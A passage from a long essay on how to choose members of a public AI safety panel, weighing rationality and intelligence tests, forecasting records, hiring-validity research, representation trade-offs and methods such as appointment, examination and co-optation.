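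Burgoyne and colleagues partly answered the first point, although they didn't use the CART. They gave 331 people in Atlanta ten tests of intelligence, memory and attention, along with four of rationality, and used the kind of statistics Ritchie had asked for. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54. A model that treated the two as the same thing fitted the data much worse than one that kept them separate, and scores on the rationality tests still correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

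But the rationality in this result is rather narrow, because Burgoyne and colleagues left out one of the four tests. It consisted of problems like this one. Skin cancer affects 1% of a population, and a test for it is right 99.5% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. How likely is a patient with a positive result to have cancer? Among 10,000 people, about 99.5 of the 100 with cancer would test positive, and so would 49.5 of the 9,900 without it, so the answer is 99.5/149, or 67%. People who did better on everything else tended to be further from the right answers on these problems. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that confusing wording was the cause, since some problems omitted information that people needed. That is plausible, but an AI panel will often face a very similar problem when it has to interpret an alarming result from an imperfect safety test.

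*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025), a news report, supports Ritchie more strongly. It describes how the psychologist Timothy Bates analysed the scores of 1,570 people on puzzles like the bat and ball and on tests of vocabulary, number skills and pattern-finding. One general ability explained performance on all of them, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the explanation. Bates called the puzzles "a great little IQ test". However, there were only a few puzzles, and most of them need some arithmetic.

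The correlation is lower for other tasks. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts it at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for many problems in probability and scientific reasoning. Some classic errors have even less to do with intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. When people see both wordings of the disease problem from the last section, the more intelligent are more likely to notice that the options are identical. In practice, a minister hears about a risk in one wording, from whoever is briefing her. But a screen has to show each candidate both versions, because you can't tell from one answer whether the wording swayed her. The screen therefore partly measures how well she notices that the versions are equivalent, so its results depend more on intelligence than the behaviour it is meant to predict does.

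If intelligence and rationality were both normally distributed and their correlation were 0.69, about 3% of people who are 2 SD above average in intelligence would be less rational than average. The share would be 10% at a correlation of 0.54 and 26% at 0.30. An intelligence test alone might therefore be nearly enough, or it might let in many people with poor judgement, depending on which parts of rationality the founders care about.

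Some evidence also suggests that rationality tests predict things that intelligence tests miss. Burgoyne and colleagues cite work on a similar battery in which people with lower scores reported more bad life outcomes, such as bankruptcy, even when the researchers compared people of equal fluid intelligence. Bankruptcy can be a real consequence of someone's decisions, but it has little in common with misjudging an AI training run.

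The answer key can be disputed. In one of Burgoyne and colleagues' problems, a sample contains about 332 people who live in farmhouses for every one who lives in a condo. Kurt, drawn at random from this sample, is single, works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. The official answer is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. But if someone thinks this description is 300 times as likely to fit a condo resident as a farmhouse resident, the odds that Kurt lives in a farmhouse are 332 to 300, which is close to even. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with the key. Estlund worried that reasonable people could reject competence tests, and this concession from researchers who use the test gives them grounds to do so.

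### Taking one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour what one already thinks. The most awkward finding for a political body is that this bias, unlike most errors on rationality tests, does not correlate with cognitive ability, as Burgoyne and colleagues note.

In 2008, Stanovich and West tested whether American students judged a dangerous car more leniently when it was American. Some students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and about 78% said the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only about 51% said Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on a university entrance test favoured their own country's car about as much as the rest did.

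Rating an argument lower because one disagrees with its conclusion can be rational. Someone who has good reason to think the conclusion false has some reason to suspect the argument. Scattered Thoughts similarly objects to the CART's measure of myside bias, because people may hold their beliefs as a result of having already heard the same arguments and found them good. This defence doesn't help the students much, though, because the facts about the two cars were identical.

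The result means that choosing cleverer members for an AI panel would not make them fairer judges of their own side. A former employee of an AI company may solve every puzzle in the table and still read her old employer's safety report more kindly than a rival's. A campaigner who does equally well on the puzzles may still judge good news unfairly after ten years of predicting disaster. Ability could even make the bias harder to deal with, because an able person can produce better reasons for the view she already holds.

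Founders could test for the bias directly by giving candidates the same safety report with the names of different companies or countries on it, although each candidate would have to judge several well-disguised reports of this kind. They could also hide the developer's name from the panel wherever possible and tell members plainly to set their own opinions aside. Burgoyne and colleagues report that students who described themselves as open-minded judged the quality of arguments better, even compared with students of equal ability, but any candidate can claim to be open-minded.

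### Keeping score of forecasts

A forecasting record comes closer to what a panel does than any puzzle. The forecaster has to find the information, decide how much it matters and put a probability on something that nobody yet knows. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual way of marking such forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%:

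The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

It doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments use a version that doubles these figures, so scores from different places may not be comparable.)

The score gives people a reason to report what they really think. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but announces *p*. Her expected score is

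*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, so she does best by making the first term zero, which means announcing *q*.

The same formula gives almost no penalty for errors about rare disasters, even when they are large enough to change a decision. Ruth would vote to resume the training run at a risk of 0.1% but not at 1%. If the true risk is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score only 0.000081 worse than one who gets it exactly right. Saying 50% about an event with a 40% chance worsens the expected score by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A high place in a tournament therefore depends almost entirely on questions with probabilities in the middle of the range, and someone could overestimate or underestimate the risk of rare events tenfold with little effect on their score.

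### The superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of academics competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date, and updated their probabilities as the news changed. After the first year, the project called the 2% of volunteers with the best Brier scores superforecasters and put them in teams together.

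*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that the correlation between forecasters' results in successive years was about 0.65. If luck had produced those scores, most of the superforecasters would have dropped back towards the average the following year. Some of this persistence may have come from the new teams, where each superforecaster had a dozen or so keen and able colleagues to argue with. Still, few selection methods are supported by evidence as convincing as a lead that lasted through a second year of new questions.

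According to Tetlock and Gardner, the superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the population, roughly the same as the Swedish members of parliament discussed in the last section. Ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70%. The rest of the superforecasters' advantage in forecasting came from things like effort, numeracy and a willingness to revise an estimate by a few points at a time.

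A record of this kind takes at least a year to build, and most suitable candidates for an AI panel have never entered a tournament, so researchers have looked for quicker measures. Himmelstein and colleagues, in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, gave people short reasoning and forecasting tasks and checked which scores went with accuracy on questions that resolved later. Another method scores people on how well they predict the answers of a group of proven forecasters, which avoids waiting for the events themselves. This method works only as long as the proven forecasters are right, because it gives a low score to a candidate who sees something they all missed.

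### Does the skill carry over to AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the adversarial collaboration, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team also read another team's arguments. The institute offered money for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

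The groups still disagreed widely about AI after four months of argument, and few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The medians were about 2% and 12% for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

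Outsiders had to decide whom to believe, and many leaned towards the superforecasters because of their record. By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved for the institute to compare the groups. Overall, it found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. On AI, both had expected much slower progress than actually occurred. These are the average probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

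| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts would have Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The specialists did better on all four questions, but these results aren't independent, because all four questions depend on how fast AI improved and someone who was right about that would have done well on every one.

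The results also do not show that the specialists are right about extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which is a reason to take their worry more seriously, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think the result will be harmless. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how much long-range risk they saw. A founder who chose members by their tournament scores would therefore get little help with the question the two groups disagreed on most.

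Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts, at least on the question of when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest answers from a large panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outperform a top-10% professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. Another of the institute's reports this year says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is doing so substantially.

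A general forecasting record is good evidence of careful thinking about world events over a year or so, but weaker evidence of careful thinking about AI. A record on AI questions would be better. Founders could ask candidates to forecast, say, fifty results that will be known within six months, from test scores to security incidents, and choose questions that can't be answered well just by extending the existing trend. This would favour people who understand the current technology.

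### What the tests leave out

None of these instruments shows whether someone is honest. Conscripts in the Finnish study answered personality-test questions about their own honesty when they had little reason to lie, but candidates for a powerful post would have a strong one. The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only from people who care more about their score than about what they could gain from a false forecast. If a panel member believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm but announces 1% to please a company, she worsens her expected score by only 0.0081. The prospect of a job at that company could easily outweigh such a small penalty.

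Resistance to pressure is just as hard to test. Candidates take the CART without a minister phoning them or former colleagues who will lose their jobs if the answer is no. The best evidence is probably how a candidate acted when she last had something to lose, such as whether a scientist published a result that her funder disliked. No puzzle can replace this evidence, although it favours people who happen to have had the chance to be brave, and referees may embellish it.

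The tests leave out concern for others by design. According to Scattered Thoughts, the CART's developers chose a "thin" notion of rationality that takes people's goals as given, because judging those goals would have involved unsolved problems in philosophy. A perfectly selfish candidate could therefore get a perfect score. This limit is sensible for a research instrument, but the founders of a body that can risk other people's lives would have to assess candidates' goals in some other way.

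### When a great deal depends on the score

Almost everyone in these studies took the tests for a small payment, for course credit or out of interest. If a seat on a powerful AI body depended on the result, candidates would prepare, and some would pay for help.

Stanovich isn't very worried about coaching. He told Visser that 16 of the CART's 20 subtests measure performance and can't be faked, and that founders could drop the four questionnaires on contaminated mindware without losing much information. He also thinks coaching for the rest would be good for people, because a candidate who has learned always to look for base rates, the background frequencies people overlook in problems like the skin cancer one, has become more rational. The Good Judgment Project offers some support, because a training course of about an hour improved its volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10% over a year.

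The best objection to this, from Scattered Thoughts, is that anyone with the relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. Someone who uses Bayes' rule on an obvious Bayes' rule question may never think of it in a meeting. Even without coaching, small changes in presentation greatly affect performance. Burgoyne and colleagues found that people got only about 6% of the abstract versions of the card problem right, but they cite earlier research in which accuracy rose sharply when the same logic came in a story about a police officer checking drinkers' ages. A coach can teach candidates to recognise the puzzle, but those selected will then meet the problem on the panel in a form no coach has covered. Stanovich himself regards the CART as a proof of concept for selection, since it doesn't yet have the norms and percentiles employers would need.

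AI makes the problem worse, because a current chatbot can solve every item in the table above. A test taken at home would therefore measure little more than whether candidates had cheated. Supervised exams would solve this, but forecasting is harder to protect. Nobody can supervise a candidate for six months, and an AI system could supply both the probabilities and the reasons for them. The founders might decide to allow this because members will use AI at work anyway. But several members might then rely on the same system and share its errors. The panel could also end up taking that system's advice on whether to release its successor.

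Competition can also give candidates a reason to forecast dishonestly. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that a candidate wants the best expected score. If only the top twelve out of a thousand get a seat, a good average score isn't enough, and she may do better to exaggerate all her probabilities and hope to be lucky. Some of those who gamble will win, and they will look like the best forecasters. Founders can reduce this temptation by setting a pass mark that a careful forecaster can expect to reach, then using some other method to choose among those who pass.

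## How much a screen would gain, and what it would cost in representation

Suppose the founders of an AI panel have a supervised test that predicts judgement moderately well. Before using it, they need to know how much better the members' judgement would be and which people would lose their chance of a seat. Psychologists who study hiring worked out long ago how to calculate the gain:

Expected gain = validity × average score of those selected

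Validity is the correlation between the test score and the quality it is meant to predict, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The average score is measured in standard deviations (SD) above the mean of everyone the founders could have chosen, and the gain is measured in SD of judgement. In a normal distribution, about 16% of people are more than one SD above the mean.

*Utility analysis* (Cabrera and Raju, 2001) points out that the formula assumes a straight-line relation between score and judgement. If the validity is 0.3, people who score one SD above the mean will, on average, have judgement 0.3 SD above the mean, and those who score two SD above will have judgement 0.6 SD above. The average score of those selected depends on what share of candidates the founders select. In a normal distribution, it equals the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of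 people above the cutoff. The cutoff for the top 10% is 1.28 SD above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.1755, so the average is 0.1755/0.10, or 1.76 SD.

| Share selected | Average score | Gain at validity 0.3 | Gain at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 0.35 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Top 50% | 0.80 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.40 SD |
| Top 10% | 1.76 SD | 0.53 SD | 0.88 SD |
| Top 1% | 2.67 SD | 0.80 SD | 1.33 SD |

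Selecting the top 1% instead of the top 10% increases the gain by only about half. These gains are averages, and individuals vary a lot around them. At a validity of 0.3, about one in five of the people in the top 1% on the test would have worse judgement than the average person.

Employers can estimate the gain in money. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, valued one SD of job performance at 40% of a year's salary, then multiplied the value of the gain by the number of people hired and how long they stayed. They estimated that the US federal government would gain $15.6 billion from each year's hiring if it chose the top 10% on ability tests instead of choosing at random. Nobody has a similar figure for judgement on an AI panel. The value could be very large even for a small gain in SD, because a dozen people would make decisions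 that affect millions.

### Compared with an election

Swedish MPs scored 0.84 SD above the average man on their conscription test. If such a test correlates 0.3 with judgement, MPs would be expected to be about 0.25 SD (0.84 × 0.3) above average in judgement, and a panel screened to the top 1% on the same test 0.80 SD above. The average MP would then judge better than about 60% of the population, and the average panel member better than about 79%. The panel's advantage is about three times the MPs' whatever the correlation, because both are proportional to it.

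The main assumption in this comparison is that elections select for nothing else that matters. Party colleagues had watched most of those MPs work on a council, and may have noticed who stayed calm in a crisis or admitted a mistake. If such qualities put the winners another 0.55 SD ahead in judgement, the screen would have no advantage.

That is plausible, because elections are very selective. A country with seven million adults and 350 seats in parliament elects one adult in 20,000, and the top 1 in 20,000 on any normally distributed quality average 4.1 SD above the mean. If the quality that wins elections had a correlation of only 0.2 with judgement, the winners would average about 0.8 SD above the mean in judgement. This calculation overstates how selective elections are, since most adults never stand, but it shows that the comparison depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

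### What lowers the gain

The table assumes that the founders choose from the whole population. In practice they would choose from applicants, whose scores may vary less. If the applicants' scores were half as spread out as the population's, the top 10% would average 0.88 SD above the average applicant instead of 1.76, and a screen with a validity of 0.3 would add 0.26 SD of judgement instead of 0.53. Any advantage the applicants already have over the population is not a gain from the screen.

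Some of the best candidates will refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues describe economic models in which able people avoid politics because they would have to give up better careers and can leave the work to others. Swedish politicians don't fit this prediction, since they earned more than other people before taking office. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that able people enter politics there because of strong personal motivation and good pay for full-time posts. A Swedish mayor's salary is typically in the top 5% of earnings, but a public panel on AI would have to compete with what AI companies pay.

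Most of the gain would remain if high scorers refused to serve for reasons unrelated to their judgement. If half of the top 1% refused, the founders could fill the seats from the top 2% and still gain 0.73 SD at a validity of 0.3. If all of the top 1% refused, the next 1% would still give a gain of 0.65 SD. But willingness to serve may depend on judgement. If the high scorers with the best judgement are also the most likely to see that the job is thankless, the seats will go to high scorers with worse judgement, and the difference won't show in their test scores.

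Coaching could also tilt the panel towards candidates who can pay for it. Suppose that 10% of candidates pay for coaching that raises their scores by one SD but does not improve their judgement. They would take about 56% of the places in the top 1%. At a validity of 0.3, the average gain would fall only from 0.80 to 0.72 SD, because even coached candidates would need a high score of their own to reach the top 1%. If the founders instead passed the top half and drew lots among them, coached candidates would get about 16% of the seats.

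Top scorers owe part of their scores to luck. On a test with a reliability of 0.86, the figure Stanovich gave for the full CART, the top 1% would average 2.67 SD above the mean on their first attempt but only about 2.3 SD on a second. The formula already accounts for this if researchers measured the validity with the same test under the same conditions. But founders shouldn't give much weight to small differences between top scorers, because chance alone would typically put two equally good candidates about half an SD apart on such a test.

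### What hiring research has found

For decades, psychologists thought that ability tests predicted job performance with a validity of about 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that a statistical correction had made this figure and many others much too high.

The correction is needed when a company hires applicants by their test scores and later compares those scores with job performance. If it hires only the top half, the low scorers are missing and the remaining scores are only 60% as spread out as those of all the applicants. This makes the test look less useful than it was for choosing among all the applicants, so researchers adjust the validity upwards, in this case by about 67%. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had usually hired in some other way. Sackett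 and colleagues calculated that these employees' scores would usually be almost as spread out as those of applicants, so the adjustment should be below 10%. Earlier researchers had often applied the large adjustment to every study.

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the new estimates with Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's from 1998. Some of the changes come from newer studies rather than the correction. The last column shows the validity that about 90% of workplaces should exceed.

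| Method | 1998 | 2022 | 90% of workplaces exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
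| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Many committees choose people by an informal chat and a long CV, both of which predict job performance poorly. Even the best method, the structured interview, varies widely between workplaces, with a validity of about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Selecting the top 10% of candidates could therefore gain anywhere from 0.32 to 1.16 SD in performance.

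The figure for ability tests is still in dispute. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts the validity lower still, at 0.22. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that ability matters more in complex jobs, so an average across all jobs understates its value in the hardest ones. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) also supports continued use of the tests. Judging an AI safety case is surely complex, so the objection about complexity, if correct, would favour ability tests for an AI panel.

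The larger difficulty is that these studies mostly measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor sees an employee's work every week, but it may take ten years to learn whether a panel member was right about an AI system. The validity of ability tests also depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reanalyses older data in which the tests had a validity of 0.27 against supervisors' ratings and 0.49 against hands-on tests of the job. Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests show what people can do at full effort while someone watches, which may differ from how they usually work. Both matter for an AI panel, whose members have to perform well on the day of a big vote and read dull reports carefully for months beforehand.

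The figures of 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore reasonable guesses for an AI panel, though 0.5 is somewhat optimistic for any single test. The methods that did best in hiring mostly have candidates do a sample of the job itself. The panel's founders could do the same by giving each candidate the safety file of an invented AI system, with some of the evidence missing or misleading, and asking for a decision, the reasons for it and a list of what else the candidate would want to know.

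### Who would lose their chance

Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.5 SD in average test score, with the same spread in each. The groups could be two countries, two professions, or people from richer and poorer families. A cutoff that passes 10% of Group A is 1.28 SD above A's average but 1.78 SD above B's, so it passes only 3.7% of Group B. A cutoff that passes 1% of A passes about 0.24% of B. A's members are 2.7 times as likely as B's to pass at the lower cutoff and more than four times as likely at the higher one. If the founders drew a panel of twelve from those who passed, they could expect about three members from B at the lower cutoff and two at the higher.

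Group B loses more representation than the difference in judgement would justify, even if the test is fair in the sense that the same score predicts the same judgement in both groups. At a validity of 0.3, a gap of 0.5 SD on the test predicts a gap of only 0.15 SD in judgement. About 7.6% of Group B would have judgement as good as the top 10% of Group A, but a cutoff that passes 10% of Group A passes only 3.7% of Group B. Hunter and Hunter describe the same effect in hiring. A more valid test would reduce it.

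Representation also depends on which test is used. In Sackett and colleagues' American data, the average gap between white and Black people's scores was 0.79 SD on ability tests, 0.23 on structured interviews and 0.10 on integrity tests. A cutoff that passed 10% of white candidates would pass about 2% of Black candidates on the ability test and 6.5% on the interview, and the interview also has higher validity.

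Under-representation also lowers the quality of decisions if the people who pass the screen share a bias, which is Estlund's demographic objection. The formula leaves this out because it only adds up the merits of individuals.

### Three remedies

Founders can reduce the loss by setting a low threshold and then drawing lots, by reserving seats for each group, or by judging candidates on several criteria. The table compares these options for Groups A and B, with a validity of 0.3 for each test.

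| Rule | Gain in judgement | Group B's share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% on one test | 0.54 SD | 29% |
| Top 10% of each group | 0.53 SD | 50% |
| Top 10% on two unrelated tests, only one of which has the gap | 0.76 SD | 35% |
| Lottery among the top half | 0.25 SD | 40% |
| Lottery among the top 80% | 0.11 SD | 46% |

Reserving seats reduces the quality of judgement very little. Hunter and Hunter found a similar result for the federal government, where quotas would have lost 5% of the gain from hiring the top 10% on ability tests. Choosing at random from everyone except the bottom 20% would have lost 83%. Their estimate of how well ability tests predict job performance is out of date, but this hardly affects the percentages, because the gain under every rule is proportional to that estimate.

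Swedish parties seem to achieve something similar without a formal quota. Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians from poorer families exceeded the typical ability of their own class by more than politicians from richer families did. That helps explain how Sweden gets able politicians from almost every background.

But quotas work only for groups that the founders can name. They can reserve seats for a country or a profession, but reserving seats for people with a low tolerance of risk is much harder, because candidates could claim whichever attitude had seats to spare. A lottery needs no list of groups, so it also protects those that the founders never thought of.

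Of the three remedies, only using several criteria can improve both judgement and representation. Each test measures something the other misses, and a group that does badly on one may do well on the other. Real tests overlap, so the gain would be smaller than in the table. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six hiring methods together had a validity of 0.61, which fell only to 0.56 when they left out the ability test, which had the largest gap between groups. But Hunter and Hunter showed that a combination could be less accurate than a strong test alone if it gave a weak interview the same weight as the test.

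Founders also have to choose between adding scores together and setting one hurdle after another. Suppose they can take 2% of candidates and have two unrelated tests, each with a validity of 0.3. Taking the top 2% on one test gains 0.73 SD. Passing the top 20% on one test and then taking the top 10% of those on the other gains 0.95 SD. Taking the top 2% on the combined score gains 1.03 SD. Research cited in *Usefulness of Selection Devices* also finds that combined scores generally do better than hurdles. However, a combined score lets candidates make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. That is fine for probability and logic, but skill at forecasting or puzzles shouldn't make up for hiding a financial interest in an AI company.

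### When a minimum standard is better

When the formula's assumptions hold, a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard can be expected to produce much worse judgement than taking the top scorers. If the test is valid, coaching doesn't raise scores and every extra point brings better judgement, the founders should take the top scorers and reserve seats for the groups they most want to include.

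A minimum standard works better if higher scores stop helping beyond some point. Members may need enough statistics to understand a safety report, but experts in statistics may judge it no better than people who merely understand it. Suppose that judgement improves with the score up to one SD above Group A's average and then levels off. A cutoff there passes 16% of A and 6.7% of B, so B's members are 42% as likely to pass as A's. Raising the cutoff until only 1% of A passed would reduce that to 24% without improving the panel's judgement. Founders can find out whether judgement levels off only by tracking people who scored well above the cutoff as well as people near it.

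The standard also makes sense when the test can detect poor judgement but can't rank people with good judgement. Someone who repeatedly gives a 5% chance to an event and a 10% chance to a narrower version of it isn't ready to decide on an AI release. If two other candidates never make such mistakes, a three-point difference between their scores may be due to luck or coaching. Brennan's argument also supports the standard, since it justifies keeping power from the incompetent but not from people who are merely good.

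The choice also depends on what else the founders need to select for. If they fill twelve seats with the twelve highest scorers, they can't turn someone down for being too close to an AI company without breaking their own rule. If they instead set a pass mark and two hundred people meet it, they can turn down thirty and still have plenty left.

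## Ways of choosing members without a public vote

The 2011 LessWrong author thought that only another elite could choose the most rational people. But if only a rational person can recognise another, every group of selectors needs an earlier group to choose it, so the process can never start.

People who can't judge a skill directly can often still choose well. A hospital manager who has never operated on anyone can hire a good surgeon by finding out how the surgeon's earlier patients fared. The founders of an AI panel could likewise stop the regress by looking at candidates' public records. They could also set a fixed test, split the choice between selectors with different loyalties, or draw lots.

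### How outsiders can recognise an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have:

- the arguments the experts make, and how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including any qualifications
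- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can check many predictions she could never have made, because they become easy to check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Outsiders need to verify only a few experts this way, because those experts can then train others and vouch for them.

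This is a good reply to the 2011 author, but it helps less with the questions that matter most for AI. Nobody yet has a record of predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the forecasting tournament described earlier suggests that a person's record on short-range questions is little help in judging how well they would predict one.

Arguments are harder for a novice to use, since she usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, but he warns that a quick and polished reply may come from coaching, the same complaint Plato made about the orator. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving up the problem as Goldman posed it, though it agrees that novices have little hope of settling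 the experts' dispute for themselves.

Interests are easier to check, because even a founder who understands nothing about AI can ask who pays a candidate. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because the other experts the founder might consult have it too.

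The number of experts who agree can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose that half of all candidates are good, and that a selector approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. One approval raises the chance that a candidate is good from 50% to 80%. To find the odds after a second selector also approves, multiply the original odds by

[P(first approves | good) / P(first approves | bad)] × [P(second approves | first approves, good) / P(second approves | first approves, bad)]

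If the second selector is equally accurate and judges independently, both ratios are 4 and the chance rises to 94%. If the second copies the first, the second ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 80%. Goldman shows that the second selector's approval adds nothing whenever she is as likely to follow the first selector's mistakes as his successes, even if she doesn't always copy him. Ten selectors who all learned about AI safety from the same few people may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

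### Appointment by officials

Ministers appoint the members of many public bodies that do technical work. The minister decides what a post requires, officials draw up a shortlist, and the minister chooses from it. In some countries, legislators then question the nominee and can block the appointment.

A minister who appoints the members can consider each candidate's whole career and look for a particular skill that the body lacks. Voters also know whom to blame for a bad choice. The typical failure is that the minister chooses people who will give the answer he wants. If he wants a model released, he can find candidates who are able, honest and sincerely in favour of releasing it, so no test of competence would reveal what he had done.

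Splitting the choice between two parties makes it harder for either to control who is selected. Since 1940, a commission in Missouri has nominated three candidates for each vacancy on the state's highest courts, and the governor has appointed one of them. Lawyers elect some of the commission's members, the governor appoints others, and a judge sits with them. The governor can't appoint a friend the commission hasn't nominated, and the lawyers can't install a judge on their own. Critics think the lawyers still have too much influence, because they help decide which names never reach the governor. An AI panel chosen this way would have the same problem if companies or campaigners dominated the shortlisting.

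### Examination

Chinese emperors chose officials by written examination for about 1,300 years, until the court abolished the examinations in 1905. Under the last two dynasties, the Ming and the Qing, a candidate had to pass locally, then in his province and then in the capital. From the eleventh century, clerks hid the candidates' names and copied out their papers so that examiners couldn't recognise anyone's handwriting. A minister's son therefore gained little from knowing the examiner, though he could still afford better tutors.

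The historian Ping-ti Ho found that about 30% of the men who earned the highest degree under those two dynasties came from families with no degree-holder in the previous three generations. Later historians objected that he counted only fathers, grandfathers and great-grandfathers, and so missed other relatives such as rich uncles. The system was open by the standards of its time, at least to men, but probably less open than his figure suggests.

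An examination doesn't quite settle who should choose the members, because someone has to write the answer key. In China, the people who set and marked the papers had themselves passed, and for almost six centuries candidates were expected to follow the interpretation of the Confucian classics by Zhu Xi, a philosopher who died in 1200. An examination on AI would go out of date much faster. Experts writing the key in early 2022 would probably have marked candidates down for expecting the progress that AI then made.

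Blind marking didn't make the results acceptable to everyone either. In 1397, every candidate who passed in the capital came from the south. The emperor ordered a review, and the reviewers upheld the marks. He had some of the officials executed and held a second examination, which only northerners passed. In the 1420s, the court began to reserve a share of the places for the north, much like the reserved seats described in the previous section.

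*The China Model* (2015), by the political theorist Daniel Bell, is the best-known modern defence of choosing rulers by merit. He argues that elected leaders serve the people who can vote for them and neglect those who can't, such as foreigners and future generations. This argument is a serious one when applied to AI. Bell would keep elections for local government and choose national leaders for their intellectual ability, social skill and virtue. Examinations can test only intellectual ability, so he treats them as an entry requirement. Officials would then have to prove themselves over decades in lower posts, and their colleagues would help to judge their character.

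Bell had earlier proposed a parliament with one elected chamber and one chosen by examination. He came to doubt that it would work, because the elected chamber would probably claim a better right to rule and sideline the other. An AI panel with a veto over an elected government would probably face the same conflict.

Bell's critics doubt that China promotes people by merit. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no evidence that officials whose provinces grew faster rose higher in the Communist Party's Central Committee, but found that ties to top leaders helped. Later work by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels. So the case that China promotes by merit seems weakest at the top, where Bell's argument most depends on it. Bell acknowledges that leaders chosen this way may abuse their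 power, that the hierarchy may become rigid, and that the public may not accept the system. Unlike elections, examinations don't give people a way to remove bad leaders.

An examination makes most sense as an early screen for panel candidates, with someone outside the field checking the marking and a different method used for the final choice.

### Co-optation

Under co-optation, existing members nominate, discuss and vote on candidates. Scientific academies choose their fellows this way. The advantage is that colleagues know things that rarely appear in a CV, such as who found the mistake in a famous result or who takes credit for other people's work. This judgement by other experts is Goldman's third kind of evidence.

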